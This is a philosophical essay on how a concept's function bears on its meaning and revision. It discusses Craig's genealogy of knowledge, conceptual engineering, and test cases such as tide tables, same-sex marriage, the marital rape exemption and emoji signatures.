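Miranda Fricker once wrote a genealogy that told a story about imaginary people, but she now prefers to take a central example of an existing practice and work out what it does for people. Her example for blame is a wronged person telling the wrongdoer, with feeling, that they are at fault. She thinks the point of this is to bring the two people's moral outlooks into line, and she explains other kinds of blame, such as self-blame, as offshoots. Queloz (2019), in *From Paradigm-Based Explanation to Pragmatic Genealogy*, accepts that this simpler method is sometimes enough.

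But there may be no central example left to study. Nietzsche said punishment had served so many purposes that nobody could any longer say for sure why people punish. In such a case, a genealogist can construct a simple prototype and add the later purposes one by one. Queloz compares this to explaining the shape of a car by starting with a plain shape and altering it to meet the need to see out, keep dry and sit comfortably, instead of describing each stage of the assembly line. This explanation shows what each feature is for, though it doesn't follow the order in which a factory fits the parts.

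A genealogy can also support a claim about a concept's function that would sound far-fetched on its own. It isn't obvious that people need anything as abstract as the concept of knowledge, but they plainly need to find out about dangers such as bears. A genealogy can start from that need, and a reader can check each step from there to the concept.

Finally, a genealogist can bring in needs specific to one time and place. Martin Kusch did this for seventeenth-century England, drawing on a history by Steven Shapin. As Gardiner recounts, natural philosophers needed informants who had nothing to gain by lying, and they believed gentlemen had nothing to gain because they were financially independent. The observations of servants in Robert Boyle's laboratory became knowledge only once Boyle or another gentleman vouched for them. Nobody could learn this from present examples or from needs all humans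 share.

### Does a tide table know anything?

Suppose a fisherman checks an accurate printed tide table to find out whether a sandbar will be under water at six. For people whose only informants were their neighbours, this would have been a new kind of case, and it raises the question of whether the table knows the answer.

Most of Craig's list fits the table. It is more likely to be right than most people at the harbour. The fisherman has it in his pocket, can read it and believes what he reads, and a respected publisher's name on the cover is a visible sign of reliability. Only honesty doesn't apply, because a table can't lie, although its publisher can. Since the list isn't a definition, this need not exclude the table. Its lack of beliefs need not exclude it either, if the creationist teacher can be a good informant about evolution. One fisherman can recommend the table to another, and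 a crew can rely on having a copy on board. People therefore have a strong practical reason to want a concept that covers both accurate tables and well-informed neighbours.

It doesn't follow that this concept is knowledge, since the concept of a reliable source would serve the same purpose. It may help to have a separate concept for people, because one can ask a neighbour further questions and has to consider whether they are lying. Craig himself distinguished informants from mere sources of information. Kusch has also argued that calling someone a knower is partly a way of honouring them, which encourages people to investigate and to report honestly. Honouring a tide table would not encourage anyone to do this, except perhaps the people who compile it. So the table falls under the concept if the concept is for marking accurate sources, but not if it is also for rewarding accurate people.

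The method does rule out some bad reasons for excluding the table. Its being made of paper and looking nothing like a neighbour make no difference to the fisherman's need. The method also shows that he may rely on the table as confidently as on a person with an equally good record, which is what matters to someone who only wants to avoid running aground.

Using the method on new cases raises another difficulty. Kusch and McKenna say that a successful genealogy has to arrive at a concept whose extension is at least close to that of the concept people actually have. English speakers generally call tide tables accurate but don't say that they know things (although some people do say that a phone knows where they are), so a genealogy on which tide tables are knowers has probably gone wrong. But this check depends on settled usage, and there is none for a really new case.

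### Fiction, origins and rival functions

Fricker once complained that stories about a state of nature give philosophers a "blank canvas" for their own preferences. Kusch and McKenna reply that Craig's story is a model of the kind scientists build, deliberately simplified and distorted. Critics can ask whether its steps are plausible, given what linguists and social theorists have found, and whether it leads to something like the real concept. They can also improve it. Williams objected that Craig took cooperation for granted, and Fricker objected that he ignored how social categories affect who counts as a good informant. Kusch and McKenna accept both corrections.

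Craig did not think the state of nature was a period like the Pleistocene. Queloz doubts that anyone ever used the concept of protoknowledge, because the pressures that Craig describes one after another would have acted all at once. However, in *Defending Genealogy as Conceptual Reverse-Engineering*, a reply to his critics, Queloz rejects the idea that a genealogy must be either a model or a historical explanation.

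Even an accurate account of a concept's origin might show little about the concept now. "Candidate" comes from the Latin for "dressed in white", but candidates no longer have to wear white. Inferring what something is from how it began is the genetic fallacy. Queloz argues that genealogies can avoid this fallacy, but they also have to avoid what he calls continuity failure, which occurs when the conditions that once gave a concept its point no longer hold. Craig's genealogy of the concept of knowledge avoids continuity failure because people still need information from others, as when they ask strangers for directions. Craig wrote that the circumstances that favour forming the concept "still exist", and that otherwise he would have no support for his account of its present core.

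Kusch and McKenna object to the word "core", though. *Homo erectus* isn't the core of *Homo sapiens* just because *Homo sapiens* developed from it, and similarly protoknowledge need not be the core of knowledge. If they are right, a genealogist can't settle a new case by giving the first need priority over later ones.

Philosophers have proposed other purposes for the concept of knowledge, such as signalling that inquiry can stop, giving assurance, identifying what one can treat as a reason for acting, or separating blameworthy from blameless behaviour. Kusch and McKenna answer that nobody has worked out any of these proposals in as much detail as Craig's. They add that a tool can have several standard functions, like a Swiss Army knife, as well as accidental ones, like a screwdriver used as a murder weapon. They allow that flagging informants and ending inquiry may both be standard functions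 of the concept, with neither reducible to the other.

This makes the genealogy more plausible but less useful for drawing a boundary, because the two functions can put the boundary in different places. Klemens Kappel holds that the concept serves to mark the point where inquiry can stop. Gardiner points out that unimportant facts should then be easier to know, since they deserve less inquiry. Someone who glances at a rough tide chart has inquired enough for a stroll on the beach, and so may know when the tide turns. But if a knower has to be a good enough informant for anyone who might ask, including the captain of a loaded tanker, the same person doesn't know.

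### The function of inquiry

Simion (2025), in *Knowledge-First Epistemology*, makes a claim that is easy to confuse with Craig's. She argues that generating knowledge is the central etiological function in the epistemic domain, and specifically of the practice of inquiry. Roughly, people keep inquiring partly because inquiry has produced knowledge before. She derives norms for belief and assertion from this function, much as a heart's proper rhythm might be derived from its function of pumping.

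Craig asked what people need the *concept* of knowledge for. A creature could be good at finding things out without having that concept, and Queloz treats the need to have knowledge and the need to recognise it as separate subjects. So Craig and Simion could both be right.

But Simion's claim is less helpful with a novel case. She explains other things in terms of knowledge, so one must already know what counts as knowledge to tell whether inquiry has fulfilled its function. She could say that the people who measured the tides and printed the table succeeded when the fisherman came to know that the sandbar would be under water at six, but that wouldn't settle whether the table also counts as knowing it.

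## The view that a concept should be revised to serve its function better

People could decide to say that tide tables know things even if the present meaning of "know" rules it out. Conceptual engineers study decisions like this. They need only the practical claim about function, not the semantic one, but they still have to show that a revised concept helps with the questions people were asking before.

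### Strawson's worry

In 1950 Rudolf Carnap proposed replacing vague everyday concepts with more exact ones that help scientists state general laws. "Fish", for example, once meant sea creatures generally, but biologists found a narrower concept more useful. Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that such replacements change the subject instead of solving philosophical problems about everyday concepts. If a scientist defines a "free" act as one that follows a certain brain signal, and then reports that most acts are free, this doesn't show whether people ever act freely in the everyday sense.

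McPherson and Plunkett (2024) describe a more general form of the objection, that a shift in topic is a "break" conceptual engineers should avoid. Herman Cappelen answers that topics are coarser than meanings, so two people can say the same thing even though their words differ somewhat in meaning. Belleri (2021) tests this on the word "torture". A United Nations definition covers severe suffering inflicted to obtain information or to punish, whereas a US Department of Justice definition required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant body function. If a prisoner's organs failed under interrogation, officials at both bodies could write that the prisoner was tortured, and they would seem to agree. If the prisoner suffered just as severely but recovered fully, they would contradict each other. Belleri concludes that judgments about whether two people are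 saying the same thing are too unstable to rely on.

Other philosophers hold that people are still talking about the same subject as long as the revised concept serves the same function as the old one.

### Haslanger on new content for an old concept

In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2019) distinguishes two ways of improving a concept. People can learn more about the things it already applies to, as when they find that poverty takes different forms at different ages. They can also change what it applies to. For example, "lunch" once meant a light meal at any time of day or night, and an invitation to lunch is more useful now that it suggests a time.

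A critic may object that a concept has its extension essentially, so changing the extension produces a new concept under an old name. Haslanger replies that there is more to a concept than its extension. Having a concept means being able to pick out certain things, notice certain features of them and coordinate with other people about them. WATER and H2O apply to the same stuff, but people use WATER to think about what to drink and H2O to think about chemicals. If drinkable water became very scarce, people might stop using "water" for steam, ice or anything contaminated, while chemists would have no reason to change H2O. Haslanger argues that people could still have the concept WATER, because they would still class water as a drink.

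The concept of a metre has already been revised in this way. Since 1798, scientists and officials have fixed its length in at least six ways to make the unit more stable and precise. Some of the changes were tiny, but they altered which lengths count as a metre, and it seems odd to say that each one abolished the old concept. Haslanger admits that the example is easy, because everyone knows what a unit of length is for. Most concepts have no designer who could say what they are for.

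For those concepts Haslanger prefers causal-role functions, meaning what a concept contributes to a social system. Her main example is MARRIAGE, which for centuries in the West applied to unions of one man and one woman. Marriage regulated sex, provided for the care of children and formed economic units. Same-sex couples began to marry within queer communities before the law recognised their marriages, which served some of the same functions. People therefore had functional grounds for extending the concept, since a category that includes these couples helps a society manage intimacy and childrearing better. Haslanger says it would still be the same concept because the wider category would take the narrower one's place in the social system. She offers this as a coherent story, without insisting that it actually happened.

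However, marriage had other effects in the same system. Haslanger, citing Claudia Goldin, notes that White working women in the United States between 1870 and 1922 mostly expected to leave their jobs when they married. They had little reason or opportunity to develop skills, which helped to keep the better jobs for men. Marriage also denied same-sex couples the rights that other couples had. On the causal-role theory these effects are functions too, and Haslanger wants society to stop serving them. So she holds fixed the place of MARRIAGE in the system, which is a looser requirement than holding all its functions fixed.

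This view may be too loose about what counts as the same concept. Suppose a state gave the rights and duties of spouses to any two adults who share a home, including brothers and sisters. The new category would have much the same place as the old one, but many people would say that the state had abolished marriage. Haslanger deliberately gives no rule for deciding such cases and leaves them to judgment.

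### Thomasson's procedure

Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions worth preserving. He says the word "freedom" is useful for talking about freedom, but people also use it to promote freedom, disparage it or make fun of it, and the list of such uses has no limit. Thomasson rejects this conclusion in *A Pragmatic Method for Conceptual Ethics* because she thinks a word's occasional uses don't count as its functions.

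Her method starts by identifying something that a group of concepts enables people to do, and that they couldn't do as well without it. This is a clue to why they kept those concepts. They can then ask whether they still want this done. If they do, they look for rules of use that would do it better, and if they don't, they may drop the word or give it another job. Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, lists four situations that call for such work, and each has its own test of success:

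- A concept leads to paradoxes, as "truth" seems to. The revision succeeds if it resolves or dissolves them.
- A concept does its job badly, like the old wide use of "fish" in biology. The revision succeeds if the concept then does the job well.
- A concept does a job that people reject, as racial pejoratives do. The work succeeds if it interrupts the harmful inferences and behaviour.
- People have a new purpose and no concept for it, as they did before someone introduced "website" or "human rights". The new concept succeeds if it serves that purpose.

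She prefers to speak of engineering words rather than concepts, and she regards words as cultural artifacts with functions and norms of use. A logician may need timeless concepts with fixed extensions to check whether an argument uses a term in two senses, but an engineer doesn't need them. The engineer can see how people changed a word's norms in the past and try to change them again.

On this method, ordinary facts can show that a choice of rules was bad. A biologist who still counted every sea creature as a fish would find few laws that hold of all fish. But the advice about which concepts to use is conditional on people's goals, and Thomasson sets aside the question of which goals they should have, all things considered. In the flax dispute, someone who cares most about quick trade and someone who wants farmers to pause before committing themselves could both follow her procedure and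 end up with different rules for "signature".

### Designing concepts from scratch

Strawson's worry is less pressing for an engineer who isn't trying to preserve an old concept. In *Conceptual Innovation, Function First*, Simion and Kelp (2020) oppose the growing pessimism about whether anyone can engineer conceptual change, and shift the emphasis from repairing concepts to innovation. They say that conceptual engineers, like designers, give an old concept a new function or create a new concept, then launch it on "a competitive market of concepts".

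Etiological functions, which depend on a concept's past effects, are central to their account. A newly designed concept has no past effects, so at first it can have only the function its designer intends. It acquires an etiological function later, if people keep using it because of what it does for them. "Homophobia" probably has one by now, since it lets people name and oppose a kind of hostility that they would otherwise have to describe at length.

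Bueno, in *Conceptual engineering*, objects that Simion and Kelp's appeal to etiological functions provides no specific mechanism for innovation. He proposes that new concepts come from refining existing ones, a process that works independently of functions. The objection has some force, because a history of useful effects can explain why people kept a concept but not how anybody came up with it. Function could still help a designer choose between candidate concepts.

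### Prinzing on marriage

Prinzing (2018), in *The Revisionist’s Rubric*, offers the kind of rule that Haslanger declines to give: "Preserve a concept's function, and you preserve the concept itself". He sees concepts as tools for thinking about and dealing with the world, and individuates them by their function. A concept can therefore survive a change in its extension, but not in its function.

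MARRIAGE is a hard case for this rule because it seems to have several functions. Prinzing lists three that it has in ordinary use:

- It keeps track of the legal aspects of marriage and endorses them.
- It upholds a religious sacrament.
- It keeps track of a special kind of exclusive romantic relationship.

A single wedding can involve all three. But people who use the concept of marriage to uphold a sacred bond between a man and a woman need it to exclude same-sex couples, while people who use it to secure equal treatment in law need it to include them. According to Prinzing, a revision has to preserve all of a concept's functions. If people can't reconcile those functions, they can't revise the concept and can only replace or eliminate it. He also takes persistent disagreement about function as evidence that the two sides have been using the same word for different concepts.

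Originalists, who hold that a concept's identity depends on its origin, argued in 2026 that appealing to function fails in the same cases as appealing to extension. If extension determines which concept people have, those who include same-sex couples in marriage and those who exclude them have different concepts. The appeal to function was supposed to let them share one concept while they argued about its extension. But people who disagree about who can marry also tend to disagree about what marriage is for, so if function determines the concept, MARRIAGE still divides into a heterosexual concept and an equal one.

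This is a serious problem for anyone who wants function to guarantee that every dispute has a common subject. It is less of a problem for the rule itself, which still allows the concept of a metre to remain the same when its extension changes. There are also independent reasons to think that "marriage" expresses more than one concept. A Catholic who gets a civil divorce but no annulment and then remarries at a registry office is married to the second spouse in law and still married to the first in the eyes of the Church. Both descriptions can be correct, and the easiest explanation is that lawyers and priests are keeping track of different things.

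The result is still awkward, because people who argued about same-sex marriage seemed to contradict one another. Marchiori and Sta. Maria (2026), in *Conceptualising conceptual resilience*, also individuate concepts by function, and accept that people who assign different functions to a concept may have different concepts. They expect this to produce disputes about what a word ought to mean, but don't think it defeats the functional view. Such disputes can have large practical consequences. Haslanger thinks the struggle for equal rights would probably have taken longer if people had recognised only queer "life partnerships", because "marriage" was already tied to legal and religious recognition.

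Some philosophers would reject the search for the function of marriage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marriage and Domestic Partnership*, they infer from the variety of marital practices that marriage is a "family resemblance" concept with no essential purpose. If they are right, Prinzing's list describes what some societies use the concept for, and the same rule might give a different result in another society.

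### Marital rape and the claims of past speakers

The seventeenth-century English judge Matthew Hale wrote that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. *The Persistence of the Marital Rape Exemption* traces husbands' legal immunity to this doctrine and describes how American courts and legislatures later removed most of the exemptions, notably in *People v. Liberta* (1984). If a lawyer in 1750 had said, "No husband has ever raped his wife," would the statement have been false, or true under a different concept of rape?

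The lawyer's statement was accurate about what courts would convict a man of. It is harder to say whether it was true in any further sense. Hale argued that a wife consented when she married and could not take her consent back, which suggests that he understood rape as sex without consent and was wrong about consent. If that was the concept, the lawyer's statement was false, and the reformers corrected a mistake without changing the concept. But people also used to understand rape as a kind of theft from the man a woman belonged to. Under that concept the statement was true, because a man cannot steal his own property.

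Under Prinzing's rule, whether reformers preserved or replaced the concept depends on what it was for. If it served to protect people's control over their own bodies, leaving out wives defeated its purpose, and reformers preserved the concept by including them. If it served to protect men's claims over women, reformers gave it a new function and so replaced it. It may well have served both purposes, which would again suggest that one word covered two concepts.

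Prinzing also notes that if the concept survived and its extension changed, marital rape seems to have been impossible in the past and to be possible now. He concedes that this sounds strange, and that old claims made with old versions of a concept can be tricky to evaluate. Part of the strangeness comes from confusing the lawyer's statement with the acts it was about. People today use "rape" in its present sense even when they talk about 1750, so whichever concept the lawyer had, they can truthfully say that husbands raped their wives then and that the law allowed it. The only open question is whether this contradicts the lawyer's statement.

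Belleri thinks the appeal to function fails to secure continuity of subject. On her view, whether a revision changes the subject depends on the kind of inquiry. People may change the meanings of their terms in a semantically progressive inquiry but not in a semantically conservative one. A historian who wants to know which acts Hale's contemporaries counted as rape would change the subject by applying a modern definition. A legislator who asks what the crime of rape should cover could apply one without changing the subject, because that inquiry permitted changes of meaning from the start.

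This seems a better answer to Strawson than Prinzing's slogan, because it explains why the same revision can be a mistake in one inquiry and the aim of another. But it covers only one inquiry at a time. A long series of inquiries, each with a small, permissible change, could end with a concept that has little in common with the original.

### Side effects and resilience

Marchiori (2025) suggests in *Conceptual affordances* that when several versions of a concept would serve its function equally well, conceptual engineers should compare what else each version would enable people to do. In psychology, an "affordance" is an action that an object makes possible for a particular user in a particular setting. A chair is for sitting on, but its designer can foresee that people will also stand on it to reach a shelf. Likewise, the concept DISORDER leads a doctor to think about diagnosis and treatment,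 but in other settings it can lead people to shun those who have the disorder.

A state could give same-sex couples all the legal rights of spouses under a separate name, and this category might serve the legal function as well as marriage does. But having a separate category would make it easier to treat these couples as second best, which is a reason to prefer the wider concept of marriage.

Affordances also affect how a concept spreads to new cases. Marchiori points out that anyone who thinks of a salad as a cold mixture of small pieces of food could predict that people would extend the concept to pasta and fruit, but nobody would have predicted the joke that the ocean is a soup, with seaweed for vegetables. Since designers can't control every use, she advises them to anticipate what they can. They still have to decide which goals matter before they can say whether a predicted use is good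 or bad.

Conceptual engineers can also try to make a concept resilient, by which Marchiori and Sta. Maria mean able to keep performing its function under pressure. One way is to define the concept so abstractly that the definition doesn't have to change when technology does. They discuss Björn Lundgren's proposal to define information security as "appropriate access" to information, where the needs of the people concerned determine what is appropriate. The drawback, which the UN's model law on electronic commerce shares, is that someone must still decide what is appropriate, so a dispute about a novel case becomes a dispute about that.

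Other concepts keep serving their function because people adapt them. The legal concept of liability serves to allocate responsibility, but it did not cover cases where a victim could not prove intent or negligence. Lawmakers added strict liability, under which pet owners may have to pay for damage their animals cause even if the victim cannot prove either. According to Marchiori and Sta. Maria, the original concept kept its function but now covers a narrower range of situations.

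They treat resilience as a matter of degree and say that only pressure can reveal it. PRIME NUMBER works very well, but nobody has seriously challenged it, so its record is not evidence of resilience, just as an old house is not evidence of earthquake-resistant design if the area has no earthquakes. SIGNATURE has a better claim, since judges have kept it in use by extending it from ink to emoji. But if Barrington-Foote was right about the pause for thought, the concept lost one of its functions when judges extended it to emoji.

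## The view that something other than function decides

Even if the judges did drop one of the functions of SIGNATURE, they may not have changed what a signature is. Some philosophers hold that a word's extension depends on a hidden nature that the familiar examples share. Others hold that a common topic keeps a word on the same subject, or that a concept's origin determines its identity. These philosophers deny that function fixes meaning, but most accept that it can guide revision.

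### Water on another planet

In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) placed the lookalike of water that Millikan discusses on Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth that even has speakers of English. The liquid they call "water" falls as rain and fills the lakes, but it is a compound with a long formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could analyse a liquid, a person on Earth and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have been in the same psychological state when they thought about "water". According to Putnam, the first person's word still applied only to H2O and the counterpart's only to XYZ.

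On his account, people point to samples, and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as those samples. This leaves a choice between two rules:

- Something is water if it is the same liquid as the samples that people in that place call "water".
- Something is water if it is the same liquid as the samples that people here, on Earth, call "water".

Putnam held that a liquid is water only if it is the same substance as the water on Earth, so XYZ isn't water even though it fills the lakes of Twin Earth. Kripke argued similarly that a metal that looks like gold but is a different element isn't gold, however well it serves a jeweller.

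This view gives a definite answer in new cases, and that answer can conflict with the functional criterion. A thirsty traveller on Twin Earth would have every practical reason to count XYZ as water, but on this view would be wrong to do so.

The theory also explains why some changes in usage look like discoveries. Koch (2021), in *Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics*, compares "fish", which people in the seventeenth century applied to whales, with "meat", which until about the thirteenth century meant nearly any solid food. If a modern speaker could argue with a seventeenth-century one about whether whales are fish, the modern speaker would be right and the earlier one wrong. On the standard account, "fish" had the same extension all along, and biologists found out that whales weren't in it. "Meat" doesn't name a natural kind, so its extension changed with usage, and a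 modern and a medieval speaker who disagreed about whether onions are meat would each be right in their own sense.

### Tracking natures as a function

A defender of function can reply that words like "water" have the function of tracking natures. In Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Thomasson argues that some terms serve to pick out kinds that help people explain and predict. A word for lithium that excluded lithium on Mars would be worse for chemistry, because location doesn't affect how lithium reacts. Her other example is her child's nut allergy, where grouping foods by whether their names contain "nut" would include nutmeg and doughnuts but leave out cashews and almonds, an omission that could be fatal.

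This explains why hidden natures matter for "water" but not for "poison", which covers both arsenic and snake venom. But once people use a word to track a nature, that nature determines which new cases the word covers, whether or not counting XYZ as water would be useful. Craig's concept of knowledge likewise covers Luigi, although he is no use to anyone who asks.

Function may matter more when a thing's underlying nature leaves open whether a concept applies to it. Putnam allowed that people's interests partly determine which similarities make two samples the same liquid. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this forces him to replace a single relation of being the same substance with several, each relative to a theory. Heavy water, for instance, contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Chemists usually treat it as a variety of water, but the operators of some nuclear reactors have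 to keep it separate from ordinary water. Pointing at a lake doesn't settle which group has the right standard of sameness.

*Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering* (Belleri 2021) discusses a similar choice that astronomers faced. From 1992 they found that Pluto belongs to a belt of objects with the same chemical composition, and in 2005 a team announced another of these, Eris. If Pluto was a planet, it was hard to see why Eris and dozens of others weren't. The astronomer Steven Soter objected that "planet" would then "lose any taxonomic utility". In 2006 the International Astronomical Union voted for a definition that excluded both Pluto and Eris. The composition of Eris hadn't settled whether to call it a planet, and Soter's reason was about what the word was for.

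### Natures outside the natural sciences

Some philosophers, including Haslanger, extend the account to social kinds. Sawyer's *The role of concepts in fixing language* goes further by separating the meaning of a word from the concept it expresses. Meaning depends on social practice and changes with it, but a concept depends on people's relation to an objective property, so a whole community can be wrong about what falls under it. On this view, the lawyer who said in 1750 that no husband had ever raped his wife was mistaken about rape, because the statement relied on a theory that was wrong about the moral facts of consent.

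Sawyer denies that concepts have functions, and thinks reformers are usually trying to correct a false theory of the subject. On this view, a revision succeeds in the important sense only if it is true, however useful people find it. Of these views, Sawyer's comes closest to denying that function should guide revision.

However, it is hard to say what objective property "signature" could represent other than doing what signatures do. If signatures in ink have a common nature, it is presumably that they identify a person and record assent. Whether a thumbs-up is a signature would then still depend on function, though on the function of signatures rather than that of the concept "signature".

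### Saying the same thing

An early proposal in Plato's *Republic* is that being just means helping one's friends and harming one's enemies. McPherson and Plunkett note that one might wonder whether this is a bizarre view of justice or a theory of something else. Cappelen would treat this as a question about topics.

His evidence that topics are coarser than meanings comes from how people report speech. In Belleri's illustration, two people say "Serena is strong", one comparing her with tennis players and the other with celebrities. "Strong" has a different extension in each remark, yet a third person can correctly report that both said Serena is strong. Similarly, people today can report what someone in the eighteenth century said about salad, although the word's extension has since changed.

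In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen argues that a topic can stay the same over time without a constant extension. He thinks its continuity depends mostly on a history of causal connections, as with a person or a tradition, but also on what speakers work out between them and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. He denies that function or any other constant feature holds a topic together. People sometimes revise a word to change its function, and he thinks they can do so and still be talking about the same thing.

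Belleri's two definitions of torture raise a problem for this view, because two reports on the same prisoner can count as saying the same thing under a loose description but not under a strict one. One could give priority to the looser description to keep topics from changing all the time, but Belleri replies that people who investigate human rights violations often need the stricter one. Cappelen accepts that the answer varies with the interpreter, and denies that philosophers who attend to exact meanings have a better point of view. His position is consistent, but it makes his theory little help to anyone who wants to know whether a particular revision has changed the subject.

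Sawyer objects that the evidence from speech reports doesn't cover the cases that matter most. Two people who call someone tall share a topic only if the heights they have in mind overlap a good deal, so tallness in five-year-olds and in professional basketball players are different topics. But scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now define them as divisible, and both definitions are about atoms even though nothing could satisfy both.

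Cappelen's account doesn't determine whether a concept applies to a novel case. The majority and the dissent in the flax dispute were both talking about signatures, so they really disagreed, but this doesn't show which side was right. A defender of function could accept everything Cappelen says about topics and still use function to choose between the two sides.

Cappelen would resist, because he doubts that words have any stable function beyond trivial ones, such as the use of "salmon" to talk about salmon. Thomasson answers that number words, at least, do something more specific. On Stephen Yablo's analysis, they let scientists state in finite form laws that would otherwise take infinitely many sentences. Cappelen himself writes, in his chapter of the collection edited by Burgess and colleagues, that "As purposes change, meanings need to change as well." He objects to letting a word's old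 function decide its new meaning, but not to revising words for a purpose.

### Origin and drift

On the originalist view of concepts, which Mark Sainsbury and Michael Tye developed, MORNING STAR and EVENING STAR both refer to Venus but are different concepts because people introduced them separately. On this view, a concept carries content, and that content can change while the concept stays the same. The content of MEAT narrowed from food in general to animal flesh, and the content of SALAD widened from dishes made mainly of green leaves to include many others.

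In *Conceptual Engineering: Discontinuity and Individuation*, Valtonen (2026) applies this to the revision of concepts. On this version, someone who thought in the twelfth century that onions are meat had the same thought as someone who thinks so today, but the thought was true then and is false now. Originalists can therefore say that a concept survived even when its extension and its function both changed.

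People normally keep the same concept by trying to use it as others do and by adding to the information they already have. People who learned that whales are mammals added this to their other beliefs about whales, so they kept the same concept. But Lavoisier didn't want to build on the theory that burning things release phlogiston, so OXYGEN was a new concept.

People can keep a concept even if they try to follow its earlier use and fail. Suppose Italian map-makers couldn't tell from Marco Polo's notebooks whether "Madagascar" meant an island or the city of Mogadishu, and they put the name on the island on their map. If they did this because they wrongly concluded that he must have meant the island, they kept his concept and changed what it referred to. If they had given up on finding out what he meant and were just naming the island, they created a new concept.

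Originalism doesn't settle novel cases either, since judges who mean to follow earlier use of "signature" keep the concept whether or not they count the emoji as a signature. Valtonen thinks that reformers can choose between revising a concept and replacing it, and that they should consider its function, among other things, partly because function affects how easily they can persuade others to go along. So Valtonen's view conflicts with Prinzing's rule that preserving a concept's function preserves the concept, but it is compatible with the advice to revise concepts with their function in mind.

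Valtonen also objects to Prinzing's rule on the grounds that all concepts have the function of storing and organising information, so function can't tell them apart. This isn't very convincing. Hearts and kidneys both help keep an animal alive, but they also have more specific functions that differ, and the same could be true of concepts.

A defender of function can also object that originalism lets concepts survive too easily. If good intentions can preserve a concept through a change in reference from a city to an island, people may keep the concept and still lose track of their original question. Losing track of the question was the original worry about changing the subject.

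### Doing without topics

Koch thinks conceptual engineers should stop worrying about topics. When they ask whether a revision has gone too far, they may be asking whether it is justified, whether it has produced a different concept, or whether they should keep using the old word. Koch argues that neither sameness of function nor saying the same thing settles all three questions, and that no other fixed test is likely to.

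Koch argues that whether a revision is justified doesn't depend on whether the concept stays the same. He adapts a proposal by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that what a man called Otto has written in his notebook should count among his beliefs. Koch imagines two philosophers who persuade almost everyone to count information on easily accessible devices as belief. A third philosopher then uses a theory of concepts to prove that they have replaced the old concept of belief rather than revised it. In Koch's view, any good reasons there were to adopt the new concept remain after the proof.

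A revision can also be justified when people no longer say the same thing with the word. The philosopher Kate Manne proposed using "misogyny" for hostile social forces that uphold a patriarchal order, although most people use it for an individual's hatred of women. If people need to think about those forces, her proposal may be a good one even though it changes what the word refers to.

A revision does not have to preserve a concept's function either. Some concepts have helped sustain racist or sexist oppression, and reformers have good reason to remove such functions and may also add new ones.

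A word can affect people apart from its meaning, and this is a separate consideration in choosing which word to use. Cappelen cites an estimate that the name "Coca-Cola" accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the company's value. Manne might likewise do better to keep the word "misogyny" for its associations than to invent a new one.

Koch therefore gives no general answer to whether a concept covers new cases such as Otto's notes. The answer depends on the purposes of the people revising the concept, which sometimes include preserving its function. Defenders of function can accept most of this. Thomasson's procedure, for instance, already lets people give a word a different function.

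However, Strawson's worry remains even if we ignore topics. *The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises the difficulty that conceptual engineers may leave the original problem unsolved even if they haven't changed the subject. Learning that a wider sense of "belief" would be more useful doesn't tell us whether Otto has a belief in the ordinary sense.

Koch also seems to go too far in claiming that the difference between revising and replacing a concept doesn't affect what people should do. It may not matter for philosophers or legislators, who are free to do either. But a judge applying a statute has much less freedom to give its words a new meaning, which is why it mattered to Barrington-Foote whether counting a thumbs-up as a "signature" would change what the word meant.

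## Whether past selection, present effects or present concerns set the function

Judges and legislators who appeal to a concept's function have to decide which of its many effects is the function, and a bad choice can turn the functional criterion into an argument for keeping an injustice. As Jorem (2022) recounts in *The good, the bad and the insignificant*, an American legal encyclopedia still stated in 1972 that a husband who forced his wife to have sex was not guilty of rape. If the function of the concept of rape was to protect such men from punishment, then by the functional criterion it should continue to exclude wives, because including them would make it serve that function less well.

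### Harmful and insignificant functions

Jorem starts with the simple idea that a concept's function is anything people use it for. People use the concept of knowledge to identify informants, but they also use it to put down someone they are arguing with ("And what do you know about that?"). Astronomers once used "planet" to pick out nine objects in the solar system, but nobody thinks they had to preserve that use. Jorem calls such functions insignificant, and he calls the protection of rapists a harmful function. The selection problem, as he calls it, is how to exclude both kinds without begging the question.

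Counting only what a concept does every time someone uses it would leave just the trivial kind of function that Cappelen accepts, which gives no guidance on how to revise a concept. It would rule out identifying informants as the function of the concept of knowledge, since a person who says "Knowledge has great value" isn't identifying one. James Woodward holds that the concept of causation helps people find relationships they could exploit to control things, but this function would be ruled out too, since nobody who asks whether an asteroid killed the dinosaurs expects to control that.

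### What a designer intended

A concept's function could also be set by what its designers wanted it to do. A historian could look this up for the metre, but nobody knows who first thought about knowledge or causation, or whether they had any purpose in mind. Kazankov (2025), in *On What Matters in Assessing Concepts*, doubts that the first people to use a word for stones could have intended it as a means of communication, since such an intention requires thoughts about words and talking.

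This option seems to give the right result for rape, but only by luck, because people presumably didn't form the concept to protect husbands. When designers do mean a concept to harm a group, that harm is its designed function, and a revision required to preserve it would be bad.

Simion and Kelp expect a successful new concept to acquire an etiological function later. But in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, Queloz (2022) asks how a designer could predict that people will keep the concept. Presumably the designer has to look at what those people care about now.

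### What kept the concept in use

To establish an etiological function, a historian must show that one of the concept's past effects helps explain why people still have it. This rules out some insignificant functions. Astronomers had the concept of a planet before they discovered Pluto, so picking out nine objects can't be why they kept it. Other cases are much harder to decide. The concept of insanity may have lasted because it helps people recognise a harmful psychological condition or, as Michel Foucault suggested, because it helps them confine those they find undesirable. Jorem points out that it isn't clear how to test one explanation against the other.

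Harmful functions are a bigger problem. Men who might face punishment had an interest in a concept of rape that excluded wives, and this could well explain why that concept survived. Queloz says a feminist critic such as Catharine MacKinnon, who thinks men shaped many concepts to suit themselves, would not want to make those concepts suit men even better. He allows that a concept's relevant history can be short and include criticism of older concepts, as with "homophobia". Someone who looks only at the past still cannot tell which inherited functions to keep.

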